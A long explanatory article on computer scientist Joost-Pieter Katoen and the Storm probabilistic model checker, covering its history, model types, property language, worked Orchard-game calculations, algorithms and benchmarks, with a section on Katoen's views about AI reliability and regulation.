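# Joost-Pieter Katoen and the Storm probabilistic model checker

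## Katoen, probabilistic model checking and his view of AI

Joost-Pieter Katoen (born 1964) is a Dutch computer scientist who heads the Software Modeling and Verification group at RWTH Aachen University in Germany and holds a part-time post at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. He works on methods for proving that programs and machines behave as they should, especially when their behaviour involves chance. Storm, an open-source program that originated in his group, applies one of these methods, probabilistic model checking. It takes a mathematical model of a system with random behaviour and automatically computes whether the system meets a stated requirement, or the probability that it does. People use Storm to study systems such as communication protocols, failing hardware, chemical reactions and robots.

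### A model, a requirement and an answer

Ordinary model checking does not use probabilities. The user writes a model, which is a precise description of every situation a system can be in and every step it can take from each one, and a requirement such as "two trains are never on the same stretch of track". The program then checks the model against the requirement. In *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) name three possible outcomes: the requirement holds, the system violates it, or the computer runs out of time or memory first. If the checker has no bugs, either of the first two results is certain for the model, but the user has to establish by other means whether the model matches the real system.

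For many systems, knowing only whether they can fail is of little use, because hardware fails sooner or later. Engineers want to know whether failure is rare enough, so they check whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state is below a threshold, such as 0.1, or compute the probability itself.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) teaches the method using a cut-down version of the children's board game Orchard that is small enough to solve with pencil and paper. One tree has two apples, another has two cherries, and a raven starts two steps from the orchard. Each round, the player rolls a die with four equally likely faces. On "apple" or "cherry", they pick a fruit of that kind, if any is left. On "basket", they pick whichever fruit they like, and on "raven", the bird moves one step closer. The player wins by clearing both trees before the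 raven arrives.

A *state* of this game is everything that matters for how it can go on: the fruit on each tree, the distance of the raven, what the die shows. How the game got there is irrelevant. Each step from one state to another has a *transition probability*, here 1/4 for each face of the die. Without the basket that would be the whole story, and the game would be a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The basket adds a decision. A model in which someone or something picks an action in each state before chance decides the next state is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Formally it consists of a finite set of states, one of them the initial state, a finite set of actions, and a function P, where P(s, α, s′) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action α in state s. (Labels on the states, such as "player has won", let the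 requirement refer to them.)

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action based on what has happened so far. Fixing a policy settles every choice, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain with a single winning probability. Different policies give different probabilities, so the natural question about an MDP is how large or small the winning probability can be.

Suppose one apple is left, no cherries, and the raven is one step away. "Apple" and "basket" win, "raven" loses, and "cherry" changes nothing. If V is the probability of winning from here, then V = 1/4 + 1/4 + V/4, which gives V = 2/3. With the raven two steps away the same reasoning gives 8/9. Working backwards like this, one eventually meets a real choice. Take two apples, one cherry, the raven two steps off, and the basket on the die. Picking an apple leaves one fruit of each kind and a winning probability of 19/24, about 0.79. Picking the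 cherry leaves two apples and 20/27, about 0.74. So the best policy takes the apple. (It pays to keep both trees in play, because an empty tree wastes throws.) Every state has an equation of this kind:

V(s) = the maximum over actions α of Σ P(s, α, s′) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′, and V is 1 where the player has won and 0 where the raven has. These are the Bellman equations, and solving them is most of what a probabilistic model checker does. By hand the answer for the opening position comes to 329/576, or 0.57118056. Storm, which by default approximates, gave Volk and colleagues 0.57118054.

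In Orchard the player makes the choices, so the maximum is the interesting number. Often, though, the choices aren't made by anyone seeking a good result. In a protocol where several computers share a counter, for example, no one controls which computer moves next, and the modeller treats that order as a choice too. Then the worst case matters, and a requirement such as "the probability of failure is below 0.1" is met only if it holds under every policy.

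The small game has 90 states. Eight ways for fruit to remain on the trees, two distances for the raven and five conditions of the die (not yet thrown, or one of four faces) make 80, and ten finished positions make up the rest. The full game has four trees of four fruits each, a six-sided die and a raven five steps away, which gives 22,469 states. Storm handles the full game easily and finds a winning probability of 0.63 for the best policy. Adding a fifth tree with its own face on the die raises the count to about 128,000, and a car is a much larger system than a board game. This growth in the number of states is called the *state explosion*, and it is why running out of memory is one of the possible outcomes. Storm's developers point out on the project's website that most techniques in the field must hold the whole system in memory at once and then solve gigantic systems of equations.

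### From a textbook to a tool

Katoen took his doctorate at Twente in 1996 with a thesis on the theory of concurrent processes, and came to model checking more or less through teaching. He told Kaminski (2023), in *On Research with Joost-Pieter Katoen*, that Ulrich Herzog, a specialist in performance analysis at Erlangen, let him develop his own course as a postdoctoral researcher and told him to do something new. In 2003 Katoen, Christel Baier, Boudewijn Haverkort and Holger Hermanns published algorithms for checking continuous-time Markov chains, in which the system waits a random period before each move. The paper won the Jean-Claude Laprie Award twenty years later. TU Dresden's notice, *Jean-Claude Laprie Award for Christine Baier and colleagues* (2023), lists Storm and PRISM, an older and widely used probabilistic model checker, among the tools based on the paper's theory.

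He moved to Aachen as a full professor in 2004. In 2008 he and Baier published *Principles of Model Checking*, a 975-page textbook. Most of it covers systems without randomness, and it introduces probabilities only at the end, which roughly matches the order in which the field developed.

By then he and his colleagues also had their own tool, MRMC, a probabilistic model checker that stored a model as an explicit list of states and transitions. Storm began as a plan to rewrite MRMC. According to the tenth-anniversary notice on Storm's website (2022), the first code dates from 11 June 2012 and the project was called "MRMC-Cpp", after the programming language C++. It became available to outsiders nearly five years later. According to Storm's news archive, the developers put the source code on GitHub on 20 January 2017 and released version 1.0.0 that March.

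Dehnert, Junges and colleagues introduced Storm to other researchers the same year in *A STORM is Coming* (2017), a paper at CAV, a leading conference on computer-aided verification. They had wanted "an easy-to-use platform for experimenting with new verification algorithms", and they considered most existing open-source checkers not flexible and modular enough for that. So they built Storm around interchangeable solvers, small components that each do one mathematical job, such as solving a set of linear equations, behind a common interface. Someone with a better method can swap it in without knowing the rest of the code, which then ran to about 100,000 lines and had more than doubled by 2023. The team also aimed for speed, and reported that Storm beat PRISM on most of PRISM's own benchmarks.

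Storm is primarily a research platform. Its developers wanted to try things out, so it gives users many algorithms and settings to choose from, and none is best for every model. Hensel and colleagues acknowledge this, using the word "sadly", in the longer journal article on Storm, which first circulated in 2020 and appeared in the *International Journal on Software Tools for Technology Transfer* in 2022.

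Several people deserve credit for Storm, so calling it "Katoen's tool" is shorthand at best. Christian Dehnert, first author of the conference paper, and Christian Hensel, first author of the journal article, are the same person; the e-mail address printed under Hensel's name still begins with "dehnert". He wrote his dissertation on Storm, won a European prize for it, and worked on the tool at Aachen until 2018. His contributions included ways to shrink very large models and to handle infinite ones by abstraction. Sebastian Junges and Matthias Volk are authors of both papers. Tim Quatmann is acknowledged in the conference paper and is an author of the journal article. In 2016, Volk was also first author of a paper on fault trees, which are diagrams of how the failures of parts combine into the failure of a whole, and Quatmann was first author of one on models with unknown probabilities. Katoen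 led the group that did this work and is an author of both Storm papers. Neither paper lists who programmed which parts.

Since then Junges has moved to Radboud University and Volk to Eindhoven. In March 2026 the code was moved to Storm's own organisation on GitHub. Development has not slowed and may have sped up. Version 1.11.0 came out in September 2025, and three more releases followed within a year. The developers announced the newest, 1.14.0, on 20 August 2026 on the project's website, Storm (2026).

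Katoen's own interests had meanwhile shifted towards programs. In 2018 he won an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council for FRAPPANT, a project on probabilistic programs that ran from November 2018 to October 2024. Probabilistic programs are computer programs that make some choices at random. They can have infinitely many states, whereas Storm's models mostly have finitely many. According to RWTH Aachen University's project page, *FRAPPANT*, such programs steer autonomous robots and self-driving cars.

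No algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic program, whether it will stop with probability one. The project's final report, CORDIS's *Formal Reasoning About Probabilistic Programs*, describes techniques that settle the question for many programs. It also describes Caesar, a new verifier that helps users prove properties of a program from its source code. JARA's *Fewer bugs, more bytes* covers a smaller follow-up grant meant to turn Caesar into a prototype that industry could use.

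### What Katoen has said about AI

Katoen has made few public remarks about AI, and most of them start from verification. When he won the FRAPPANT grant, he was already arguing that simulation was not good enough for the software in self-driving cars. In the University of Twente's *Making uncertain software predictable*, he explains that you never know when to stop simulating and that simulations cannot guarantee correct operation under extreme conditions.

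The first of these is weaker than it sounds. Under a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's), about 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. The second is serious, because rare disasters are exactly what one wants to know about in a car. Estimating a probability to within one in a million takes nearly two trillion runs under the same bound, though cleverer sampling reduces that number a lot. Katoen was convinced that formal verification would make such programs predictable. Six years of work on FRAPPANT showed that he was right about many programs, though theoretical results show that no method can work for all of them.

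By 2024 Katoen was asking whether anyone can guarantee that AI systems in general are safe and dependable under uncertainty, according to a talk abstract circulated by Kassing (2024) in *UnRAVeL Survey Lecture*. His examples of uncertainty included noisy data, mechanisms that are random by design, a robot that cannot see everything, and an environment that behaves in unknown ways. He advocated "model-based, formal verification and synthesis". In synthesis, the computer completes a partial design so that the result meets the requirement, instead of checking a finished design afterwards. The University of Twente's list of his publications includes a four-page paper with almost the same title as the talk, from a conference in Marrakech in November 2025.

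He speaks more broadly and personally in an interview with Barbara Steffen of METAFrame Technologies at AISoLA, an interdisciplinary conference on AI. The interview went online in October 2025, but a PDF was already available in February. The AI system they have in mind throughout is ChatGPT.

In *Let's Talk AI with Joost-Pieter Katoen* (Katoen and Steffen), Katoen begins by saying "I'm not an AI expert". He does claim to know about AI components in safety-critical systems such as robots, cars and satellites. These must be reliable, he says, and must not show "unexpected or potentially dangerous behaviors". His example is a robot that has to find its way out of a labyrinth in as few steps as possible, to save energy, without bumping into the other robots there. The question is whether one can construct a planner that is sure to manage this. It is essentially the Orchard question, with collisions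 in place of the raven.

Besides reliability, he wants the output of a neural network to come with a justification, such as a certificate that a person can easily check. He also thinks trust requires fairness as well as correctness. His example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used software to identify people who might be abusing the system, and the software discriminated against ethnic minorities. Politicians resigned over it. The case supports his point but also shows a limit of his method, because a model checker would have detected the problem only if somebody had included equal treatment in the requirement. He said "I think we're not there yet" about whether people can rely on what AI components suggest.

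Steffen asked Katoen to place the future capabilities of AI on a scale from 1, the systems of the day, to 10, systems that surpass human capabilities. He answered "a 4 or 5", but he called it a rating of his optimism, so it isn't quite clear that he was answering her question. He gave that rating in the time of ChatGPT and may well choose a different one now. He granted that AI has enormous potential, citing the programs that beat world champions at Go, and said he hoped he was wrong to be sceptical. The doubts he gave were about people's expectations. He thought too many people hoped for a silver bullet, and he cited the growing belief that AI tools can write software by themselves. He advised getting a second opinion on whatever an AI system produces.

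Katoen's plainest worry about AI is its use in war. Drones and machine learning were already in use in Ukraine and in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and he feared their use would grow, which he called "a serious cause for concern". He also expects AI to change how people live together, and wonders what happens to a business that replaces most of its staff with AI agents. As a scientist, he is uncomfortable that specialists often cannot explain why their techniques work. He mentions that prominent people at NeurIPS, the field's flagship conference, have compared deep learning to alchemy.

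Katoen wants AI to be regulated. Steffen asked whether he meant rules aimed at safety, and he said yes, the safety of human beings: "We definitely need regulations in this area." He thinks politicians and strategists have to be involved and that computer scientists cannot carry the responsibility alone. He did not name a particular law or say what the rules should require or who should enforce them.

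The interview does not cover whether people could lose control of advanced AI systems, and Katoen is not known to have commented on that question elsewhere. His silence does not indicate a view either way.

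## Writing a model and asking Storm a question

A Storm user chooses a type of model, describes the system, states the property, and then reads off a value and perhaps a policy. Storm rejects a model with a syntax error, but it can't check whether a well-formed model describes the right system, so the early steps need the most care.

### Choosing a type of model

The type of model depends on whether time passes in separate steps or continuously, and on whether chance decides everything or someone or something also makes choices.

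| | Chance only | Chance and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | Discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) | Markov decision process (MDP) |
| Continuous time | Continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) | Markov automaton |

Hensel and colleagues give a typical use for each. Their DTMC example is Herman's protocol, in which identical computers in a ring start with several tokens among them and must get rid of all but one. No method without randomness can do this, so the computers flip coins. Their CTMC describes signals inside a cell, where a biologist may ask how likely a protein's concentration is to be high after ten seconds. The MDP is the shared-counter protocol from the previous section. For Markov automata, they use a scheduling problem in which jobs of random length wait for a few processors, and each time a job finishes, someone has to choose which jobs run next.

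The Markov automaton is the most general of the four. As Dehnert and colleagues explain, a Markov automaton without choices is a CTMC, and one without delays is an MDP. The simplest type that fits is usually the right one, since some of Storm's analyses, such as those for hidden states, don't work on Markov automata.

In Storm's continuous-time models, delays must follow an exponential distribution, so the time already spent waiting does not affect how much longer the wait is likely to last. This describes many random hardware faults fairly well, but not a timer that fires after exactly five seconds. Probabilistic timed automata can handle such timers. Storm does not support these automata, but Hensel and colleagues name PRISM as a tool that does.

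### Describing the system

Nobody wants to type in the 22,469 states of the full Orchard game. Storm does accept a plain list of transitions, in which the line `0 1 0.3` means that state 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, but this only suits tiny models and models that another program has generated. Most users write in the PRISM language instead. They declare variables with finite ranges, such as the number of apples left, and commands that change them. A command for the raven could look like this:

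`[moveRaven] raven>0 -> 1 : (raven'=raven-1);`

The action moveRaven is possible only while the raven's distance is above zero, and it reduces that distance by one with probability 1. Throwing the die is a command with several outcomes, each with its own probability.

Commands are grouped into modules, and modules that share an action name must take that action together. Volk and colleagues use this in their Orchard model. When the die shows the basket, the player's module allows the action "choose apple" whether or not any apples remain, but the module for the trees allows it only if at least one does, so the player can't pick from an empty tree.

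Storm also accepts several other input formats. JANI is an exchange format that the makers of several model checkers designed together so that the same model could be used in many tools. Reliability engineers can supply dynamic fault trees, which extend ordinary fault trees with spare parts and with failures whose order matters. Storm also reads generalized stochastic Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places, some of them after random delays. The two Storm papers add probabilistic programs written in a small language called pGCL, which Storm translates into JANI. The current list of inputs on Storm's website omits these programs, so it is worth testing that route before relying on it. Storm has separate executables for fault trees (`storm-dft`), Petri nets (`storm-gspn`) and models with unknown probabilities (`storm-pars`).

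Python programs can also call Storm's functions directly through the package stormpy. Stormvogel, a Python library developed mainly at Radboud University, is for people who would rather not learn a modelling language. They write one Python function that lists the actions available in a state and another that gives the possible next states with their probabilities. Stormvogel then starts from the initial state and follows every action until it finds no new states. This search would never end if the model had a counter that could grow forever, so Stormvogel stops at a maximum size that the user can change.

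In every format, the hard part is deciding what a state has to contain. Volk and colleagues leave out the number of players, because everybody plays on the same side, and the contents of the basket, because they can be worked out from what is left on the trees. To count the rounds, they attach a *reward* of 1 to each throw, and Storm adds up the rewards without storing the total in the state. Counting up to forty rounds inside the state could have made the model about forty times larger.

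### Stating the property

Storm's notation for properties is close to PRISM's. The main question about Orchard is

`Pmax=? [F "PlayersWon"]`

where `F` means "eventually" and the label in quotation marks picks out the states in which the players have won. `G` means "always", and `a U b` means that a holds until b does. `F<=20` sets a limit of 20 steps, or 20 time units in a continuous-time model. With a threshold in place of the question mark, as in `P<0.1 [F "unsafe"]`, the answer is yes or no.

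When a model contains choices, Storm rejects a bare `P=?` because the property must specify whether to compute the highest or the lowest probability. If the property has a threshold, Storm chooses for itself. According to *Properties*, a guide on Storm's website, it maximises for "less than" and minimises for "greater than", so a property reported as true holds under every policy. This is useful for checking that a machine is unlikely to fail, but it can mislead someone looking for a good plan. In the small Orchard game, the best player wins with probability 0.571, and a player who always makes the worse pick wins with probability 0.556. The property `P>=0.56 [F "PlayersWon"]` is therefore false, even though the best player meets the threshold. A question about the best player has to use `Pmax`.

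The `R` operator is for queries about rewards. Volk and colleagues used it to find that the full game lasts between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds on average, depending on how the player chooses. Queries can also be conditional. For example, the best chance of winning drops from 0.63 to 0.32 given that the raven at some point gets within one step of the orchard. `multi(...)` combines several goals, such as finding the longest average game among policies that win at least 60 percent of the time.

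### Reading the value and the policy

Storm computes the highest probability of reaching a goal by solving the Bellman equations from the previous section. It sets V(s) to 1 in every goal state and to 0 in every state from which no policy can reach the goal. The zeros must be set explicitly because the equations may not determine them. Once the raven has won, for example, the game stays in the same state for ever, so that state's equation would be just V = V, which any number satisfies. Storm finds the states that get 0 before solving the equations, by analysing which states can reach which others.

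Even then, the equations can have more than one solution. Suppose a state offers the actions "wait", which changes nothing, and "try", which succeeds half the time and otherwise fails for good. The equation for the maximum probability of success is V = max(V, 1/2), and both 1/2 and 0.9 satisfy it. The true probabilities are always the smallest solution, as *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) points out. Some algorithms need special care for this reason.

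Orchard has no waiting action, so working out the probabilities by hand is safe. As before, with one piece of fruit left, the player wins with probability 2/3 if the raven is one step away and 8/9 if it is two steps away. The next positions to work out have two pieces left.

With one apple and one cherry left, three of the four faces remove a piece. If the raven is one step away, the fourth face loses the game, so the player wins with probability 3/4 · 2/3 = 1/2. If the raven is two steps away, the fourth face leads to the position just solved, so the player wins with probability 3/4 · 8/9 + 1/4 · 1/2 = 19/24.

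When two apples and no cherries are left, only "apple" and "basket" help, and "cherry" changes nothing. With the raven one step away, V = 1/2 · 2/3 + 1/4 · V, so V = 4/9. With the raven two steps away, V = 1/2 · 8/9 + 1/4 · V + 1/4 · 4/9, so V = 20/27.

These two values are why the best policy takes the apple when two apples and one cherry are left. With the raven two steps away, that position has a value of 145/216, or about 0.671, before the die is thrown. Storm's answer for the full game, 0.6314, requires only this kind of arithmetic.

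Storm can also return the policy that achieves the value it computes. For a plain "eventually" question, the policy needs only one fixed action per state. If the question limits the number of rounds, the best action may also depend on how many rounds are left, so the policy may need memory.

A table with thousands of rows is hard to learn anything from. Volk and colleagues tried to turn the Orchard policy into a decision tree and got one with 15 layers. They then used PAYNT, a companion tool that searches for policies. Within a minute it found the short rule "pick from the fullest tree", but they first had to give it the right tests, such as "apples are the most plentiful fruit".

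Users can also apply a policy to the model, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain that Storm can analyze again. Under the policy that Storm found for winning, the player picks all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.77, compared with 0.91 under a policy aimed only at picking the cherries.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

So far, every face of the die has had an exactly known probability. Failure rates and sensor errors, however, are usually estimates, and calculating an answer to four decimal places is of little use if the inputs are rough.

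The simplest remedy is to give Storm probability intervals. Volk and colleagues let each face of the six-sided die have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, instead of exactly 6/36. The best policy wins with probability 0.4315 under the least favorable probabilities in these intervals and 0.7961 under the most favorable. In this game, this small change to the die matters much more than how well the player chooses.

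The source of the spread is visible in a single position, with one piece of fruit left on the tree and the raven one step away. Two faces of the die win, one loses and three change nothing, so a fair die gives a 2/3 chance of winning. At worst, the winning faces have probability 5/36 each and the raven 7/36, which lowers the chance to 10/17, or 0.59. At best, the chance is 14/19, or 0.74. These shifts accumulate over a game, which lasts more than 20 rounds on average.

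An interval model allows a different bias in every state, so the die may favour cherries while the player needs apples and switch to apples once the player needs cherries. The two extremes, 0.4315 and 0.7961, are therefore valid limits for a die with one unknown bias, but probably loose ones. The answer to this kind of question is the same whether the bias in a given state stays fixed or changes on every visit. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces the corresponding result for rewards to the researcher Iyengar.

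A parametric model can express that it is the same die throughout. It uses symbols for the unknown probabilities, and the same symbol may appear in many places. Let the raven's face in the small game have probability p, and let the other three faces share the rest equally. With one apple left and the raven one step away, the winning probability is

2(1 − p) / (2 + p),

which is 2/3 when p = 1/4. This is a *solution function*: put in any p, and it gives the answer without another run of the model checker. With the raven two steps away it becomes 4(1 − p)(1 + 2p) / (2 + p)².

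The formula has already grown after one extra step. Storm computes such functions by removing states one at a time. If s leads to t through u, it deletes u and connects s to t directly, multiplying the probabilities of the two steps. Each removal multiplies and adds formulas, and Volk and colleagues report that the result is very large even for the 90-state game. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, give a chain whose solution function is (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ). Multiplied out, it has 2ⁿ terms, which is over a million for 20 parameters. But the growth is exponential only in the number of parameters, so large models with few parameters can be manageable. For a circuit model with about 300,000 states, the computation took around 90 seconds and produced 4,640 terms.

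Often the user only needs an assurance that the requirement holds for every value in some range, not the function itself. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) introduced *parameter lifting* for this purpose. *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, by Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), gives a small example. A system must take three steps in a row to fail, with probabilities p, 1 − p and q, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The probability of failure is always below 0.2, because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4 and q is at most 0.7, so their product is at most 0.175.

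Parameter lifting drops the requirement that both p's be equal. Each state can have its own value, and only the ends of the range matter, so every state gets two actions, "low" and "high". The result is an ordinary MDP, which Storm can solve. Its maximum here is 0.6 · 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.294. A maximum below 0.2 would have completed the proof, but 0.294 is inconclusive because no single p can produce it. The range therefore has to be split. For p between 0.3 and 0.4 the maximum is 0.196, so that part is done. For p between 0.4 and 0.6 it is 0.252, so that part has to be split further. The proof takes at least six checks.

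With many parameters the number of pieces grows too large, and Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15 unless the shared parameters have little effect. Heck and colleagues did better on some models by first merging the steps that use the same parameter. In the example, p and 1 − p become one step with a probability of at most 0.25, so a single check is enough. Their method solved some models with up to 100 parameters within seconds.

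### When the state is hidden

In an MDP, the policy's choices can depend on the full state. This can make results far too pessimistic. For example, an attacker who has to guess a password always succeeds if the guess can depend on the password itself. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), each state has an observation that other states may share, and the policy's choices can depend only on observations.

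Volk and colleagues first hid the number of fruits and let the player see only which trees still had any. The winning probability didn't change, because the player can keep count of the fruit picked. Then they had a thief take fruit at random before the game starts. This leaves less fruit to pick, so a player who sees everything wins with probability 0.66574, compared with 0.65986 for a player who doesn't know what was stolen.

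The small game shows why hiding the theft only slightly lowers the player's chance of winning. Suppose the thief takes one piece, from either tree with equal probability. The player now has a *belief*, a probability for each state the game might be in: 1/2 for two apples and one cherry, and 1/2 for the reverse. When "basket" comes up with the raven two steps away, the player can only guess which tree is fuller. The winning probability is 19/24 after a right guess and 20/27 after a wrong one, an average of 0.766. The pick also shows the player which state the game was in, because the tree is empty afterwards only if the guess was wrong. Over the whole game, hiding the theft lowers the winning probability from 0.671 to 0.663.

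In general, after action α and observation z, the new belief in a state s′ that has this observation is

b′(s′) = Σ b(s) · P(s, α, s′) / (probability of observing z),

with the sum over all states s. Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, have an example in which an action leads to one state with probability 3/5, to a second that looks the same with probability 1/5, and otherwise back to the start, which looks different. A policy that observes the shared appearance should believe in the first state with probability 3/4 and in the second with 1/4.

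The player always knows their own belief, so replacing states with beliefs turns the POMDP into an ordinary MDP, and the Bellman equations apply again. But a finite POMDP can lead to infinitely many beliefs.

No algorithm can get round this in every case. Consider a POMDP in which all states look alike, so a policy gets no information along the way and amounts to a fixed list of actions. Suppose we want to know whether some list reaches the goal with probability above one half. Trying longer and longer lists will eventually find one if it exists. If none exists, the search never ends, because a longer list might always do better. This is essentially the emptiness problem for probabilistic finite automata, which read a list of symbols and move at random. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable*, presents three proofs that no algorithm solves it. Approximation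 doesn't help either. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, recall older results showing that no algorithm can always tell a highest probability above 2/3 from one below 1/3.

Storm therefore returns a lower and an upper bound. It explores some of the beliefs and assigns values to those where it stops. For the upper bound, it can assume that the true state is revealed there, which can only raise the value. In the small game with the thief, stopping at once would give an upper bound of 0.671, slightly above the true value of 0.663. Bork and colleagues also replace beliefs with mixtures of nearby ones from a finite grid, which again can only raise the value. For the lower bound, Storm can use the value that a known policy achieves from the stopping points onwards. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*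 (2022) reports lower bounds that were mostly less than 10 percent off, on models with up to tens of thousands of states.

The bounds are valid whenever Storm stops, but they may not meet however long it runs. In the Orchard game with the thief, they agree to five decimal places. This game is an easy case because the theft happens only once and the player can never lose track of the fruit after that. Fijalkow and colleagues proved that the value can be approximated to any precision for a class of POMDPs with this feature, in which the state, once known, stays known.

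For a requirement such as "the probability of failure is at most 0.1 under every policy", an upper bound of 0.08 proves that it holds, and a lower bound of 0.12 proves that it doesn't. If the lower bound is 0.08 and the upper bound is 0.12, the question remains open, and more exploration may or may not settle it. The prospects are better when the goal is to choose a policy that minimizes the probability of failure. Fijalkow and colleagues cite a 2025 result that this minimum can be approximated in every POMDP.

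## Choosing an algorithm and judging the answer

For a model without hidden states, Storm normally prints one number instead of two bounds. The default method doesn't guarantee how close this number is to the true probability. It is usually very close, as in the small Orchard game, where the error was in the eighth decimal place. But it can be badly wrong without any warning, so anyone who relies on a result should know roughly how Storm got it.

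### How value iteration can stop too early

*Value iteration* starts with the value 1 in the goal states and 0 everywhere else. It then applies the Bellman equations repeatedly, computing each state's new value from the old values of the states that can follow it. After n rounds, a state's value is the highest probability of reaching the goal within n steps. The values never decrease, and they approach the true probabilities but may never equal them. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), value iteration is the most common method in probabilistic model checkers because it is fast and can handle large models.

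Value iteration may never reach the exact answer, so the program needs a rule for stopping. It usually stops when a round barely changes the values. Suppose that in each step a machine finishes its job with probability 10⁻⁷, breaks down for good with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise carries on. Finishing and breaking down are equally likely, so the true probability of eventually finishing is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, and the first round raises the value to 10⁻⁷. If the program stops at any change below 10⁻⁶, it stops after that round and reports 10⁻⁷.

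Storm's default test is relative, meaning it compares the change with the value itself. This helps, but the answer can still be far off. With a relative threshold of 10⁻⁶, value iteration on this machine runs for about 912,000 rounds and stops at 0.083, a sixth of the true value. PRISM uses the same threshold by default, but in 2019 it stopped with an error message after 10,000 rounds, which is better here than returning a wrong answer.

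Value iteration approaches the true probability from below, so stopping early underestimates the chance of reaching a goal state. If that state is a crash, the system looks safer than it is.

### Methods that guarantee the error

*Interval iteration* adds a second set of values that start at 1 and decrease. The true probability always lies between the two sets, so the program can stop once the gap is small enough. For the machine above, getting within one part in a thousand takes about 38 million rounds, some 40 times as many as it took to produce the wrong answer. Most models converge far faster.

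The upper values can get stuck when a policy can wait. In the earlier example with the actions "wait" and "try", the equation was V = max(V, 1/2), so a value that starts at 1 stays at 1. A tool therefore has to find the groups of states in which a policy can remain indefinitely and treat each group as a single state.

*Optimistic value iteration* does not compute the second sequence for most of the run. It runs ordinary value iteration until that stops, guesses that the true values are at most slightly higher, and applies the equations to the guess. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound. For the machine, the equations would raise a guess just above 0.083, so the method would reject it and resume value iteration with a stricter threshold, while a guess of 0.5004 would pass. A second program can easily repeat this check, which is the idea behind the certificates in *Fixed Point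 Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*.

Hartmanns, Junges, Quatmann and Weininger compared the main algorithms in *A Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (2023). They concluded that value iteration, plain or optimistic, is a sensible default and that other algorithms are better in particular settings.

Interval and optimistic value iteration are *sound*, meaning they guarantee a result within a stated distance of the true value, apart from rounding errors. Rounding errors are tiny at first (a computer's usual number format stores 1/10 with an error of about 5·10⁻¹⁸), but they can build up over millions of operations. Storm's exact mode avoids them by calculating with fractions. These fractions would get longer with every round of value iteration, so Storm uses other methods, such as *policy iteration*, which fixes a policy, solves the resulting linear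 equations exactly, improves the policy and repeats.

Another method is *rational search*, which takes an approximate answer and looks for a simple fraction nearby. In the small Orchard game, Storm's approximation was 0.57118054, and the fraction with the smallest denominator within a millionth of that is 329/576, the exact answer. Storm then checks whether the fractions it found for all the states solve the equations. If they don't, it tries again from a better approximation.

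Exact mode can't handle time limits in continuous-time models, because the answers involve exponentials, which are generally not fractions.

### Engines and solvers

Storm also has to hold the model in memory, and the user chooses how by setting the *engine*, for example with `--engine hybrid`.

| Engine | How it holds the model | What it handles |
|---|---|---|
| sparse (the default) | A matrix listing every transition with non-zero probability | Everything Storm can do |
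| dd | A decision diagram throughout | Discrete-time models only |
| hybrid | A decision diagram, with the part relevant to the property converted to a matrix | All four basic model types, but fewer kinds of property |
| dd-to-sparse | A decision diagram, converted to a matrix whatever the property | Nearly everything |

A *decision diagram* tests one variable at a time and stores identical parts only once. For example, 30 machines, each either working or broken, have over a billion possible states. A diagram representing the states with an even number of broken machines needs only about 60 nodes, because after each machine it only has to record whether the count so far is even or odd. Value iteration gives different states different values, so fewer parts are identical and the diagram grows. The hybrid engine avoids this by doing most of the arithmetic on a matrix.

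Storm and PRISM use the same engine names differently. Storm's "hybrid" engine works like PRISM's "sparse" engine, and Storm has no equivalent of PRISM's "hybrid" engine.

Storm can also shrink a model before solving it. *Bisimulation minimisation* merges states that behave the same way. For instance, the two trees in the small Orchard game are interchangeable, so "two apples and one cherry" can share a state with "one apple and two cherries", which reduces the eight combinations of remaining fruit to five. But Storm usually has to build the whole model before it can merge anything. Two other engines avoid building the whole model. One explores only the parts that seem to matter for the question, and the other merges states more aggressively and refines the result until its bounds are tight enough. Both are limited to reachability in discrete-time models.

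Storm's engines use about 15 solvers. To solve the linear equations for a Markov chain, Storm can use one of several outside libraries or eliminate states one by one. It also has two libraries for decision diagrams, CUDD and Sylvan. Hensel and colleagues generally found CUDD better for many operations on small diagrams and Sylvan, which uses several processor cores, better for fewer operations on large ones.

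Few users will want to work through all these combinations, so Storm has an *automatic* engine that picks one. It uses a decision tree with 30 leaves, based on simple features of the model description such as the number of parallel components and the average range of the variables. The possible choices are the sparse engine, the sparse engine with exact arithmetic, the hybrid engine, and dd-to-sparse with bisimulation.

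### How the settings performed

Hensel and colleagues tested seven configurations of Storm on 96 benchmark instances from QComp, the friendly competition among such tools. An instance is a model with fixed parameters and one property. Each run had 30 minutes and 12 GB of memory, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from a reference value by more than 0.1 percent.

| Configuration | Solved | Wrong | Out of time | Out of memory | Not supported |
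|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparse | 73 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 0 |
| hybrid | 67 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| dd | 40 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 42 |
| bisimulation | 59 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 7 |
| sparse, sound | 73 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 0 |
| sparse, exact | 43 | 0 | 12 | 27 | 14 |
| automatic | 84 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

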